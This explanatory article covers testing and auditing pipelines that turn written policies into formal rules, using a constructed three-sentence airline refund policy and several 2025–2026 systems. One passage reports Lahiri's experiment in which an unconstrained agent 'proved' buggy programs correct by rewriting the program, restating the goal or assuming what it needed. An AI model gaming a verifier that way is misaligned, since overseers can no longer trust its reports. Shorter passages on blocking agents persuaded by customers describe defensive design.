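# Testing and auditing pipelines that turn written policies into formal rules

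## What the pipeline does and where it can go wrong

A policy is a text in ordinary language that sets out what an organisation allows, requires or forbids. Examples include refund terms, a hospital's instructions on who may open a patient's file, a tax statute, and the operating instructions a company gives to an AI agent. People apply policies by reading them, but a computer that has to grant or refuse thousands of requests a day needs rules, which are statements in a formal language that a program can evaluate without interpreting prose. Formalization is the process of turning a piece of policy text into a rule, and the word also refers to the resulting rule.

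For a long time, specialists turned written policies into formal rules by hand. *PolicyKG* (2026), a paper on the policies of universities and similar institutions, describes an everyday case in which a registrar reads a paragraph, decides what it means and configures a rule in the system. Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, now do part of that reading. Developers usually arrange the work as a pipeline of stages, each with a defined input and output that somebody can check separately. The open question is how reliably the final decision matches what the policy meant when every stage passes its check.

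### Why anyone turns a policy into rules

In customer service, the pressure to formalize policies comes from AI agents that can change bookings or issue refunds through software tools. Developers usually put the policy in the model's instructions and rely on the model to comply. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) moves the policy outside the model. Its system turns the airline sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocks the flight-changing tool whenever the reservation is in basic economy. The program that checks the rule takes no part in the conversation, so the change is blocked even if a customer persuades the model to attempt it.

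Access control has long had a similar need. Habib, Zhang and Haider explain in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) that hospitals, universities and companies write down who may do what, but a system that checks every access automatically needs the same content in formal form. They target a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard that stores permissions as a graph. "Doctors may read patient records" becomes a line labelled "read" from a point labelled "doctor" to a point labelled "patient record". Commercial products also exist. On 3 March 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced the general release of one in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Teams describe in English which tools an agent may use, and the software converts the description into Cedar, AWS's open-source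 policy language.

Statutes have been turned into formal rules for longer than other kinds of policy. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) traces hand-built executable law back to a 1986 version of the British Nationality Act in the logic programming language Prolog. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the French public finance administration has coded parts of its tax law in the language Catala, and in 2020 a department of the New South Wales government translated a community gaming regulation into code, which the state's consumer agency then used to build a compliance tool. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) notes that private companies in the United States use similar logic programs in consumer tax software.

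### A refund policy in three sentences

Real policies run to many pages, so a small one helps. The following policy is constructed and belongs to no airline.

1. A refund must be requested within 24 hours of booking.
2. A passenger who did not travel on a flight that operated gets no refund.
3. A passenger who was denied boarding gets a refund.

With an arrow for "if … then", each sentence becomes one rule:

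1. `hours_to_request > 24 → not refund`
2. `flight_operated and not travelled → not refund`
3. `denied_boarding → refund`

The variable `hours_to_request` is a number, the time between booking and request. The others are either true or false.

Even here the translator has made choices. The deadline rule counts a request at exactly 24 hours as on time, which is one reading of "within". It also requires every refund to meet the deadline, but doesn't guarantee a refund to a passenger who meets it. The equally simple rule `hours_to_request ≤ 24 → refund` would give a refund to every passenger who met the deadline.

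### From the text to the decision

The pipeline begins by splitting the document into pieces, usually with ordinary code, and giving each piece an identifier. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for turning AI governance documents into rules, describes a trade-off in choosing the size of the pieces. A single sentence can be cut off from a qualifier in the sentence before or after it, while overlapping windows of text can lead the model to produce the same rule twice. The system can also filter the pieces before any model reads them, by looking for signs of an enforceable clause such as words of obligation, exception cues, deadlines and named actors. Such filters save money but can lose requirements. For example, a filter that kept only sentences with "must" or "may" would keep the refund deadline and discard the other two sentences,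 since "gets a refund" contains neither word.

The pipeline next extracts requirements, and nearly every system uses a language model for this step. For each piece of text, the model has to identify who is concerned, what they may or may not do, and under which conditions. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026), a pipeline for access rules, has the model extract six elements: decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose. A single sentence may contain several requirements, which the model then has to separate. Distinguishing prohibitions from permissions is the delicate part, because the two can differ by one word. To keep the model from making that choice, Yu and colleagues restrict it to completing the phrase "block when" with a condition from a fixed list. Code then determines whether the result is a prohibition or a precondition.

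The model usually puts its answer into an intermediate representation, a fixed form that ordinary code then turns into rules. Many systems do the extraction and fill in the form in one call to the model. Habib and colleagues use a form with slots for the subject, action, target and condition. A grammar restricts the model's output during generation so that every completed answer fits the form. Because subjects and targets have separate types, the model cannot produce a rule in which a patient record reads a doctor, but it can still name the wrong record.

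Rules are built from a schema, which lists the variables, types or conditions they may use. People may write the schema in advance, as in Yu and colleagues' system, or a model may propose it from the document, as in the AWS service described in *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*. Either way, the schema limits what rules can be about. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns of this with the example of a student who claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is fake, the check may find the claim valid.

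Compiling converts the filled form into rules, normally with ordinary code. Habib and colleagues' compiler creates a point in the graph for "doctor" and another for "patient record", unless they already exist, and connects them. The same form always gives the same graph, but a compiler that matches names exactly will treat two names for one thing as two things. Some systems have no such step and use a model to write the rules. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* prompts a model again to produce the final rules in a policy language called Rego, and *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) has a model translate the text into Datalog, a rule language from database research.

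The earlier steps handle each passage separately. The combining step puts the rules from different passages together, merges duplicates and decides which rule prevails where two apply. This step is unavoidable in legal texts because statutes state a general rule and then add exceptions, often some distance away. *Catala* (2021) presents a language designed to make this pattern easy to express. The refund policy also needs the combining step, because its second and third sentences both apply to a passenger who was denied boarding on a flight that operated.

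Pipelines often use an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver at this point, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic formulas can all be true together. Given the deadline rule, the fact that `hours_to_request` is 30 and the claim that `refund` is true, the solver will report that no assignment of values satisfies all three, so the claim contradicts the rule. To show that a claim follows from the rules, the software gives the solver the rules, the facts and the opposite of the claim. If these cannot all be true, the claim must hold. Datla and colleagues use a solver to look for rules that require and forbid the same thing in overlapping situations. The solver works only on the formulas and has no access to the sentences they were translated from.

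The rules then go into an enforcement engine, the program that permits or blocks each request. The engine's language may not be able to express everything in the rules. NIST's reference engine, the Policy Machine, accepts files in a language that cannot express conditions, so Habib and colleagues' export keeps the conditions as comments. The engine does not evaluate comments, so it permits requests even when the conditions are not met. A stricter export leaves out conditional permissions, so the engine denies those requests even when the conditions are met.

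An engine also needs conventions for cases where rules conflict or none applies. In Palumbo and colleagues' system, a denial overrides a permission, and a default applies where neither exists. A refund request made two hours after booking and well before departure triggers none of the three refund rules, so the default determines the outcome. Some products don't enforce the rules. AWS's Automated Reasoning checks only return findings, and the customer's application controls what happens next, whereas the gateway in AgentCore, the product released in March 2026, itself blocks the call.

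The last step, fact grounding, assigns values to the variables anew for each case. Sometimes code can look these values up. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) gives the example of a car assistant that must close any window open more than 20% when it turns on the air conditioning. A tool reads the window positions, and code compares each with 20. Yu and colleagues accept facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, never from the agent's claims, so tricking an agent into asserting "the user has approved this" does not change the facts used.

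When the facts of a case are written in prose, the pipeline uses a language model again to translate them. AWS's service uses models to turn "I'm a full-time employee and I've been here for 18 months" into `isFullTime = true` and `tenureMonths = 18`, and a solver then compares these values with the rules. AWS says that the solver's step is mathematically sound but that the translation before it may contain errors. A model could make such an error with the refund rules if a passenger writes "they turned me away at the gate", because the airline may have oversold the flight or the passenger may have arrived after the gate closed. Only the first is denied boarding in the usual sense.

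Designers must also decide how rules handle missing facts. In Yu and colleagues' system, a precondition blocks the action until the supporting fact is present, but a prohibition whose fact is missing allows the action without warning. Their compiler therefore generally uses preconditions where the policy requires confirmation or authorisation.

### One typical error at each stage

The table uses the refund policy throughout.

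| Stage | Usually done by | Typical error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the text | Ordinary code | Missed sentence | A filter discards the denied-boarding sentence, and no rule represents it |
| Extracting requirements | Language model | Reversed permission | `denied_boarding → not refund` |
| Filling the form or schema | Language model | Dropped condition | "On a flight that operated" disappears, so passengers on cancelled flights get nothing |
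| Compiling | Ordinary code | Duplicate variable | One rule sets `refund`, another sets `refund_due`, and the engine consults only one of them |
| Combining passages | Ordinary code, sometimes with a solver or a person | Unhandled exception | Nothing settles which rule prevails for a passenger who was denied boarding |
| Loading into the engine | Ordinary code | Condition the engine cannot express | The engine cannot compare times, so the 24-hour limit survives only as a comment |
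| Fact grounding | Ordinary code or language model | Wrong fact | The system records a passenger who came late to the gate as denied boarding |

Several of these errors leave behind well-formed rules and produce the same symptom. If a passenger who was denied boarding gets no refund, the cause may be a missed sentence, a reversed permission, an unhandled exception or a wrong fact, and the refusal alone does not show which. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* advises customers to inspect the values assigned to the case before the rules. Among the faults it lists that affect the values is having two variables with overlapping meanings, such as `tenureMonths` and `monthsOfService`. An example of a faulty rule is one that grants parental leave to all full-time staff when the source also requires a year of service.

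### What a check can be about

Faithfulness means that a rule has the same meaning as the passage it came from, and coverage means that every requirement in the policy is represented by a rule. Either can fail without the other. If the denied-boarding rule were deleted, the two remaining rules would still be faithful, but coverage would be incomplete. Dropping a condition from the no-travel rule would make that rule unfaithful, even though every sentence would still have a rule. AWS reports the two properties as an accuracy score and a coverage score, each between 0 and 1.

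Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues point out in *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* that formal languages usually express less than ordinary ones, so a formalization can preserve only the aspects of meaning that matter for the task. They therefore distinguish the criterion for sameness of meaning from the validation criterion, which is a computable approximation of it. A pipeline can run only the approximation, so a good score is evidence of faithfulness to the extent that the approximation is close.

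Traceability is a recorded link from each rule to the policy sentence it came from. Yu and colleagues store the sentence word for word inside the rule. Catala's users write each line of code beside the statutory text it implements, so that lawyers can compare them. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025), on turning legal provisions into Python code, calls the link a "paper trail". Palumbo and colleagues check the links in both directions, which exposes requirements without a rule as well as rules without a requirement. A link doesn't show that a rule is correct, since the reversed rule in the table would still link to the right sentence.

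Testing means running checks. For example, a solver looks for contradictions in the rules, or a tester submits a refund request made 30 hours after booking and expects a refusal. In an audit, someone accountable for the conclusion examines the records and results together. An auditor of the refund system would want to know which version of the policy the model read, who edited the rules afterwards, who decided that refusal was the right answer at 30 hours, and what happened to the tests that failed. Whether the auditor can find this out depends partly on engineering choices. AWS lets an application run on either an editable draft of the rules or a numbered version that nobody can alter, and only the numbered version lets an auditor match the rules in force to the rules that passed the tests.

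## What correct stages imply about the whole

If every stage of a pipeline preserves meaning, the whole pipeline does too, provided a few conditions hold. The proof is short, but the conditions deserve more attention because a real pipeline can violate them even when every stage passes its check.

### The composition argument

Call the policy text x₀. The stages turn it into x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, the rules inside the enforcement engine. Suppose that each of these versions has a definite meaning, and take that meaning to be a function that assigns a decision to every possible case. The meaning of a refund policy is then a complete table of which passengers get a refund. Writing M(x) for the meaning of x, stage number i preserves meaning if

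`M(xᵢ) = M(xᵢ₋₁)`

When this holds at every stage, the equations link up:

`M(xₙ) = M(xₙ₋₁) = … = M(x₁) = M(x₀)`

If every stage is correct, the rules in the engine give the same result as the policy text in every case. This holds for any number of stages, however each one works internally. A developer can therefore replace one stage and recheck only that one.

The argument needs five things to be true:

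1. The equation holds for the input that each stage actually receives. A compiler that handled every hand-written form in its tests may still mishandle a form that a model filled in.
2. Neighbouring stages read the version that passes between them in the same way.
3. The equation covers the whole text and the whole rule set, because comparing one rule at a time can miss the way rules interact.
4. The policy text has a meaning that somebody can write down and compare with the meaning of the rules.
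5. Fact grounding gives the engine the true facts of the case.

The need for stages to interpret a variable the same way is easy to overlook. Suppose the stage that writes the deadline rule uses `hours_to_request` for the time from booking to request, but the tool that supplies its value computes the time from request to departure. The rule matches its policy sentence, and the tool passes its own tests. If a passenger who booked two months ago requests a refund ten hours before departure, the tool returns 10 and the engine concludes that she met the deadline, although she missed it by weeks.

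Some organisations need less than full equality. A bank or a hospital may care mainly about false approvals, which are cases that the rules accept although the policy does not allow them. Write A(x) for the set of cases that version x approves. If no stage ever approves more than the one before it, the sets nest:

`A(xₙ) ⊆ … ⊆ A(x₁) ⊆ A(x₀)`

If every stage of a pipeline is strict, the pipeline produces no false approvals, though it may refuse people who are entitled to approval. The stricter of Habib and colleagues' two exports fits this pattern, but the looser one does not, because it turns conditions into comments. A single loose stage removes the guarantee, however strict the others are, because that stage could approve a case that the policy forbids.

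### Why the first stage has no proof

Nobody can prove that the first formal version means the same as the policy text, because a proof needs both meanings in formal terms and only the rules, once written in a language with exact semantics, have such a meaning. A lawyer could carefully formalize the policy by hand, and a solver could then prove the model's rules equivalent to the lawyer's version. But that version is also a formalization of the text, and whether it is faithful would still be unproven.

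Mensfelt and colleagues surveyed 81 papers on translating ordinary language into formal languages and concluded that fully formal and automated verification of the translation "appears impossible even in principle". Researchers mostly rely on people to judge the translation directly or compare it with a reference solution. Automated evaluations often check only the final answer. In one of the survey's examples, a system translates a short text about squares and shapes into logic, and the evaluation compares the resulting verdict (true, false or uncertain) with the known one. A wrong translation can easily produce the right verdict, because there are only three possibilities.

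People can still judge translations well. Mensfelt and colleagues leave open whether a system could be trained to understand both the prose and the formula and see whether they correspond, as people can. Such a system's verdict would be evidence with an error rate, like a careful reader's, and could not supply the missing equation.

### Smith, Fetzer and the replies

Computer scientists argued about this limit long before language models existed. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, opens with a false alarm on 5 October 1960. The American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar signals were reflecting off the moon, which had risen. The people assessing the threat didn't believe the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York.

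Smith thinks a proof that the system's program was correct would not have helped. Designers first form a model of the world, which keeps some details and drops the rest. In the terms of that model, they then write a specification, which describes the desired behaviour, and a program, which produces behaviour step by step. A proof of correctness shows that any system obeying the program satisfies the specification. Because the program and the specification rest on the same model, a proof will leave out the moon if the model does. He adds that no theory covers the relation between the model and the world. He wanted computer scientists to call the result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

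His simplest example is a program that factors numbers. The specification requires two numbers A and B whose product is C. Somebody writes the program, proves that it meets the specification, tries it on 14 and gets 1 and 14. The proof is sound, but the specification's author forgot to exclude 1. A revised specification that requires both numbers to differ from 1 still admits −1 and −14. Similarly, a contract for refrigerators can specify the temperature, power consumption and price, but nobody would think to add that the door must not fling projectiles when it opens. Policies also depend on unstated assumptions. None of the three refund sentences limits a passenger to one refund per ticket, because any human reader assumes that limit.

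In a policy pipeline, the schema plays the same role as Smith's model. The student with the fake doctor's note in AWS's documentation is a smaller example of the problem Smith illustrates with the moon over Greenland, because the circumstance that decides the case has no variable. Smith also asks whose intention counts. He imagines a chain from a public that wants peace, through a president and a defence department, to a technician who has to tell a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. Each person could do exactly what the previous one asked, and the technician's program could still be far from what the public wanted.

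He thought proofs had some use, because trying to prove something forces designers to spell out their model and exposes many simple bugs. For real confidence he looked to long experience in use. He warned that simulations can't replace that experience, since their builders define them in terms of the same model.

The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program verification* that deductive proof can apply to algorithms, which are logical structures, but not to programs, which are causal models of those structures. He considered a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance "not even a theoretical possibility". In a policy pipeline, his objection applies to the engine running on a physical server, while Smith's applies to the text and the world it describes.

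In *Editorial Process Verification*, ten verification researchers (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) angrily accused Fetzer of attacking a "straw man". They said that their field had never promised an absolute guarantee and that its technical papers carefully set out the limits of proofs. They also pointed to verification work on compilers, operating systems and hardware. Fetzer replied in the same issue by distinguishing absolute verification, which is conclusive but cannot apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which can apply to them but is not conclusive. He also denied having called verification useless. Much of the dispute was therefore about what the field had claimed. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten signatories, later wrote in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", which is close to what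 Smith had said in 1985.

Thirty years after Fetzer argued that programs cannot be verified, Ladkin (2019) refuted him in a few lines of a mailing-list post titled *Fetzer*. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is always true, the proof takes one step, so a real program can be verified. But a proof establishes only what its specification demands. An empty set of refund rules, for example, would pass a check for contradictions.

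Crocker (2019) offers a more practical defence in a post in the same discussion. He expects a specification to contain far fewer errors than an unverified program, because specification languages are designed with safety in mind, specifications are shorter, and tools can check them too. This argument applies well to compiling and enforcement, where a compact rule set is compared with a longer program, but less well to extraction, where the rules are the specification and have to match prose.

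In a policy pipeline, experts in the subject cannot handle only the prose and leave everything after it to logicians, because the combining step also requires knowledge of the subject, even though it looks like pure logic. *Engineering and Software Engineering* rejects a similar division in a formalist proposal it quotes, which assigned the "pleasantness problem" of what people want to psychology and experiment, and the "correctness problem" to the manipulation of symbols. The paper argues that even a program for the greatest common divisor requires knowledge of the relevant mathematics as well as the programming language.

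### Two faithful rules and an impossible passenger

The second and third sentences of the refund policy became these rules:

`flight_operated and not travelled → not refund`

`denied_boarding → refund`

Each rule matches its sentence, and a reviewer who compared them one at a time would accept both. The usual next step is to check with an SMT solver whether all the rules can be true together. They can, because a passenger who travelled as planned and asked for a refund two hours after booking satisfies all three, whatever value `refund` takes.

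Now consider a passenger whom the airline turned away from an oversold flight, which then left without her. The no-travel rule makes `refund` false and the denied-boarding rule makes it true, so no assignment of values fits her case. Combined, the two rules imply

`denied_boarding and flight_operated → travelled`

In words, anyone denied boarding on a flight that operated must have travelled on it. If the schema also records the obvious fact that such passengers do not travel, the rules imply

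`not (denied_boarding and flight_operated)`

and the passenger becomes a logical impossibility. The rule set still passes the satisfiability check, because it has room for everybody else.

Whether she gets a refund depends on the software. In an engine where denials override permissions, as in Palumbo and colleagues' system, she doesn't get one. A service that uses a solver to prove claims by contradiction can "prove" both that she gets a refund and that she doesn't, because her facts contradict the rules before anyone adds a claim. To prevent this, the service has to check first that her facts are consistent with the rules.

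The deadline rule adds a conflict of its own. Together with the denied-boarding rule it implies

`denied_boarding → hours_to_request ≤ 24`

A passenger who booked a month ahead cannot request a refund for denied boarding within 24 hours of booking. Repairing the no-travel rule would not change that.

The composition argument fails here at the condition about whole texts. A person who reads the policy takes the denied-boarding sentence as an exception to the sentence before it, so the meaning of the text is more than the meanings of its sentences joined by "and". A translator can write the exception into the rule:

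`flight_operated and not travelled and not denied_boarding → not refund`

The repaired rule has a condition that its source sentence lacks, so a check that compared each rule with its own sentence would rate it as less faithful than the rule that caused the problem. A language with built-in exceptions, such as Catala, avoids this, but someone still has to declare which sentence is the exception. The text offers little help with the deadline. The airline may want to give passengers who were denied boarding 24 hours from the flight, or no deadline at all, and only the policy's owner can decide.

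### How small error rates add up

Few stages are perfect, so it helps to know how their error rates combine. Let pᵢ be the probability that stage i changes the meaning of the input it receives. If the other conditions hold, a wrong result requires at least one stage to have changed the meaning, and therefore

`P(wrong result) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ`

The probability that a pipeline gives a wrong result is at most the sum of its stages' error probabilities, whether or not the errors are related. If each of seven stages has a 2% chance of error, the pipeline gives a wrong result at most 14% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one stage fails is 1 − 0.98⁷, or 13.2%. The chance of a wrong result can be lower than that because a later error sometimes cancels an earlier one.

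The sum soon stops being useful for individual rules. Suppose a pipeline translates each rule faithfully with probability 96%, a figure chosen for illustration, and a policy needs 50 rules. The sum of the error probabilities is 200%, which bounds nothing. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 rules are right is

`0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.13`

So a translator that sounds excellent delivers a fully faithful set about one time in eight, with two wrong rules in an average set. Now add a check that leads to the correction of 80% of the errors and introduces none. The error rate per rule falls from 4% to 0.8%, and the chance of a fully faithful set becomes

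`0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 0.67`

To reach 95%, each rule would need about a 99.9% chance of being right, which means correcting more than 97% of the original errors. Even then, the rules might conflict, as the refund rules do. But a wrong rule affects only the cases it applies to, so a set with two bad rules may still decide most requests correctly.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a model that misunderstands "denied boarding" will probably misuse it wherever it occurs. In the extreme case, either all 50 rules are right or all 50 are wrong, and the chance of a perfect set is 96% instead of 13%. The average number of wrong rules is two in both cases, but most imperfect sets have one to four wrong rules when errors are independent, while every rule in an imperfect set is wrong when errors are fully shared.

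An auditor who reads only a sample of the rules can miss isolated errors. If two of 50 rules are wrong, a random sample of ten misses both about 64% of the time. But the auditor can find a misunderstanding that has damaged every rule by reading any one of them carefully.

Correlation does more harm between a translation and its checks. A second check that independently catches 80% of what the first one missed would bring the error rate per rule down to 0.16% and raise the chance of a fully faithful set to 92%. If it misses exactly the errors that the first check missed, the chance stays at 67%. A model that reviews its own translation may repeat the misreading that caused the error, and only experiments can show how often that happens. The 80% could also be an overestimate if a developer measures it by inserting mistakes and counting how many the check finds, because inserted mistakes may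 be easier to spot than the ones a model makes.

### Where verified software still failed

Verified software is a test of the composition argument, because its developers have proved some of their stages correct and other researchers have looked hard for bugs in the result. The closest parallel to a policy pipeline is CompCert, a C compiler that translates programs into machine code in a series of steps. Its developers have machine-checked proofs for much of the translation.

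For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had compiled the program incorrectly. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another.

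The study tested CompCert, a compiler with parts that have been proved correct, alongside other compilers. The bugs that made CompCert produce wrong code were in its unproved parts. The contrast with the other compilers was sharpest in the middle end, where a compiler improves a program after reading it and before generating machine code. The blog post *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019) quotes the study's finding that "the middle-end bugs we found in all other compilers are absent" from CompCert.

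Yang and colleagues give two reasons to test a verified compiler. The proof relies on formal descriptions of C and of the machine's language, which are complicated and may contain mistakes. The proof also usually doesn't cover parsers, libraries and the code that reads and writes files. Later testing did find problems, though milder ones. In a reply under Regehr's blog post *Trust, But Verify*, a commenter who is evidently a CompCert developer credits Csmith with helping to validate the formal description of C and with finding missing cases in which the last part of the compiler stopped with an internal error. A proof that every output is right can be sound even if some inputs produce no output, just as every rule produced from a policy can be right even if some requirement has no rule.

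Csmith writes C test programs whose results don't depend on any of the 191 kinds of behaviour that the C standard lists as undefined or the 52 it lists as unspecified, so each program has a single right result. Nobody can exclude the ambiguities from a refund policy in this way, so two translations of it may differ without either being plainly wrong.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems designed to keep data shared by several computers consistent despite crashes and lost messages. All three had machine-checked proofs, but code review and testing found 16 bugs. The last column of the table adds hypothetical counterparts from a policy pipeline.

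| Location | Bugs | Example | Policy counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer connecting verified code to the operating system and network | 11 | Verdi's server expected a whole request from a single read and crashed on a partial one | A tool supplies a time in minutes where the rule expects hours |
| Verification tools | 3 | Incompatible libraries led IronFleet's framework to accept incorrect programs | A script reports "no conflict" after the solver has crashed |
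| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not ensure that each request takes effect exactly once | No rule limits a passenger to one refund per ticket |
| Verified protocol code | 0 | None | None |

A sound proof can rest on a false assumption, as Chapar's did. The algorithm it implements is correct for the reliable network it assumes, but Chapar's servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. When the network delivered an old update twice, the server applied it again and overwrote a newer value. A user could then see the reply to a message without seeing the message.

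These results are what we would expect from the composition argument. If a proof covers a step and its assumptions hold, the step has none of the bugs the proof rules out. Any remaining bugs must come from an unproved step, a false assumption, a weak specification or a faulty checking tool. In more than eight months of work, Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for protocol errors in the verified systems and found none, but they found many when they reviewed known bugs in unverified systems. The faulty connecting parts were typically a few hundred lines long, in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines. A testing toolkit aimed at those parts could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

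The sample is small, and all three systems were research prototypes. Fonseca and colleagues also left the operating system, the core verifier and the hardware out of the study, which partly explains why so many of the problems they found were where components connect. Policy teams have a further reason to be cautious. In these systems, the proofs covered the hardest part of the work. In a policy pipeline, proofs can cover the compiler and the solver's reasoning, but the hard parts are reading the policy and establishing the facts.

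### A checked proof after an unchecked translation

*Neuro-Formal Verification* (Lahiri, 2026) presents a pipeline in which a language model's output goes to a proof checker. It has the same structure as the policy pipelines but verifies Python programs. The model reads a program's documentation and formally specifies what the library functions do and which inputs the program may assume. It then translates the program and the property to be proved into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and searches for a proof. The model writes its assumptions before it sees the property, and software then freezes them along with the translation so the model cannot adjust them to make the proof easier.

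He tested it on 206 entries, half correct programs and half buggy ones, using GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model at the time. The pipeline reached a verdict on 128 entries and got 118 of them right, a precision of 92%. An agent given the same task without separate stages or frozen parts "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones, and the verifier accepted every proof. In 57% of the unsound cases the agent had rewritten the program, in 35% it had restated the goal using its own helper functions, and in 8% it had assumed something it needed.

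Separating the stages made a large difference, even though nobody had proved the translating stages correct. The remaining errors were mostly where the theory predicts. Lahiri traced eleven wrong verdicts from the proving and refuting halves of the system, and ten depended on assumptions about a program's inputs. In two, the model had translated a Python list as a list of whole numbers, which excluded the fractional inputs on which the buggy program failed. In another, the documentation did not say that a divisor had to be positive, and the pipeline used a negative divisor to refute a correct program. One of the ten was a mistake in the benchmark, whose tests included a negative number that the documentation ruled out.

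The eleventh is a clear case of correlated error. A buggy program returned one more than the largest number in a list. When the model wrote its formal definition of "maximum", it copied the program's loop, including the step that added one, so the verifier correctly confirmed that the program matched the definition.

Lahiri writes that the workflow "should not be construed as end-to-end formal verification" because nobody has formally established the meaning of the source language, the description of the environment and the translations between them. The programs were also small, with a median of seven lines. The experiment began with properties that a model had already translated from English into Python in earlier research, so the 92% does not measure how well a model performs that translation.

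## Static checks on the compiled rules

A static check examines the rules without running them on any case. It needs no expected answers and takes little time, so developers can repeat it whenever a rule changes. It is good at finding rules that could not work under any reading of the policy.

### Five defects that need no test case

Suppose the airline in the refund example gives its requests to an AI agent with two tools. `find_booking` takes an email address and returns a booking. `issue_refund` takes a booking number and pays the money back.

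The most basic check is whether the rules are valid in their language. If the schema declares `hours_to_request` as a number, a validator rejects a deadline rule that compares it with the text "one day". Validators can also catch rules that use a value that may be missing. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a bookstore application that shows premium offers to customers with at least two years of membership. The number of years is optional in a customer's record, so Cedar's validator rejects a rule that compares it with 2 without first testing that it exists.

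People also write policies that fail validation. Mostofa and colleagues collected 228 public code repositories with access policies in Cedar, Rego or OpenFGA. Between 41% and 56% of the developers' own policies failed validation, depending on the language. The *Reparo* pipeline returns the validator's error messages to a model for repair, and 99% to 100% of its policies end up valid. But the valid policies gave the expected decision in only 82% to 87% of test requests for Cedar and 76% to 80% for Rego, compared with at least 98% for OpenFGA. Some of the mismatches may be due to errors in the tests, because a second model worked out the expected decisions and human reviewers accepted 92% to 97% of a sample of them.

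A contradiction check looks for rules that give opposite answers in the same case, and its value depends on how the developer puts the question to the solver. Asking whether all the refund rules can be true together misses the passenger who was denied boarding. The solver finds her if the developer asks, for each pair of rules with opposite outcomes, whether any case meets both conditions. For the no-travel and denied-boarding rules, the question is whether this can be true:

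`flight_operated and not travelled and denied_boarding`

It can, so the solver reports a conflict and returns her case as the example. A set of 50 rules has at most 1,225 pairs, few enough to check.

A rule may conflict with nothing and still never apply. A translator who runs two deadlines together might write

`hours_to_request > 24 and hours_to_request < 12 → refund`

No number meets this condition, so the rule never grants a refund. It also never produces an error message, so the fault is hard to notice in use. A prohibition with the same fault would never block anything.

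Rules for an agent's tools can block the action needed to satisfy them. For example, the instruction "identify the booking before doing anything else" could become a rule that blocks every tool until the agent has found the booking. That rule would also block `find_booking`, so the agent could never find the booking.

A rule may also read a value that its tool does not receive. For example, a rule on `issue_refund` might check the departure time, although the tool takes only a booking number. If the rule allows refunds only when the departure time is acceptable, it blocks every refund, and if it blocks them only when the time is unacceptable, it never blocks any.

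### How NOMOS checks its rules

To find out how often a language model produces defects like these, Yu and colleagues used NOMOS to compile the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, a public benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. NOMOS works in four passes. PARSE splits the document into clauses and records the position of each. EXTRACT, the only pass that uses a language model, proposes rules for each clause. RESOLVE checks the proposed rules and repairs or rejects the faulty ones. MATERIALIZE writes out the surviving rules with their source sentences, along with a report of every repair and rejection.

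The extraction model was gemma-4-26B, an open-weight model that a company can run on its own machines. Because its answers vary, the pipeline ran it on the policy five times and kept only the rules that a majority of the runs produced.

The model chooses conditions from a fixed list, which has 34 entries across three domains. People prepare the list once per domain, along with two tables. One table shows which tools can clear a condition, and the other shows which values the condition reads. For example, "User not authenticated" clears when the agent calls a tool that looks up the customer's ID. In an earlier version, the model could phrase conditions freely, and some rules in one domain came out reversed and blocked exactly the case the policy permitted. These errors disappeared with the fixed list.

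A proposed rule consists of a condition and the tools it guards. RESOLVE takes it through these steps:

1. Reject the rule if its condition is not on the list.
2. Reject it if only a tool could clear the condition and the domain has no such tool.
3. Drop any tool that the domain does not have. Allow "all tools" only if the condition is a general one.
4. If the condition is the user's confirmation, drop the tools that only read data.
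5. Drop any tool that has none of the values the condition reads.
6. Drop any tool that can itself clear the condition.
7. Reject the rule if no tool is left.

Another check looks for rules that require incompatible states for the same tool, such as an order that must be both pending and delivered. Every step compares names in lists, so the pass takes milliseconds and needs no solver. It also doesn't refer back to the policy text.

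### The rule that blocked authentication

The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the beginning of the conversation, by email or by name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocked all tools until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools needed for authentication, `find_user_id_by_name_zip` and `find_user_id_by_email`. An engine enforcing the rule as written would have refused every action in every retail conversation.

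A human reader would probably not object to the proposed rule, since it means almost the same thing as the policy sentence. RESOLVE compares the rule's tools with the table of tools that satisfy the condition, finds two that appear in both, and removes them from the rule. The repaired rule applies to ten tools and still requires authentication before the agent uses any of them.

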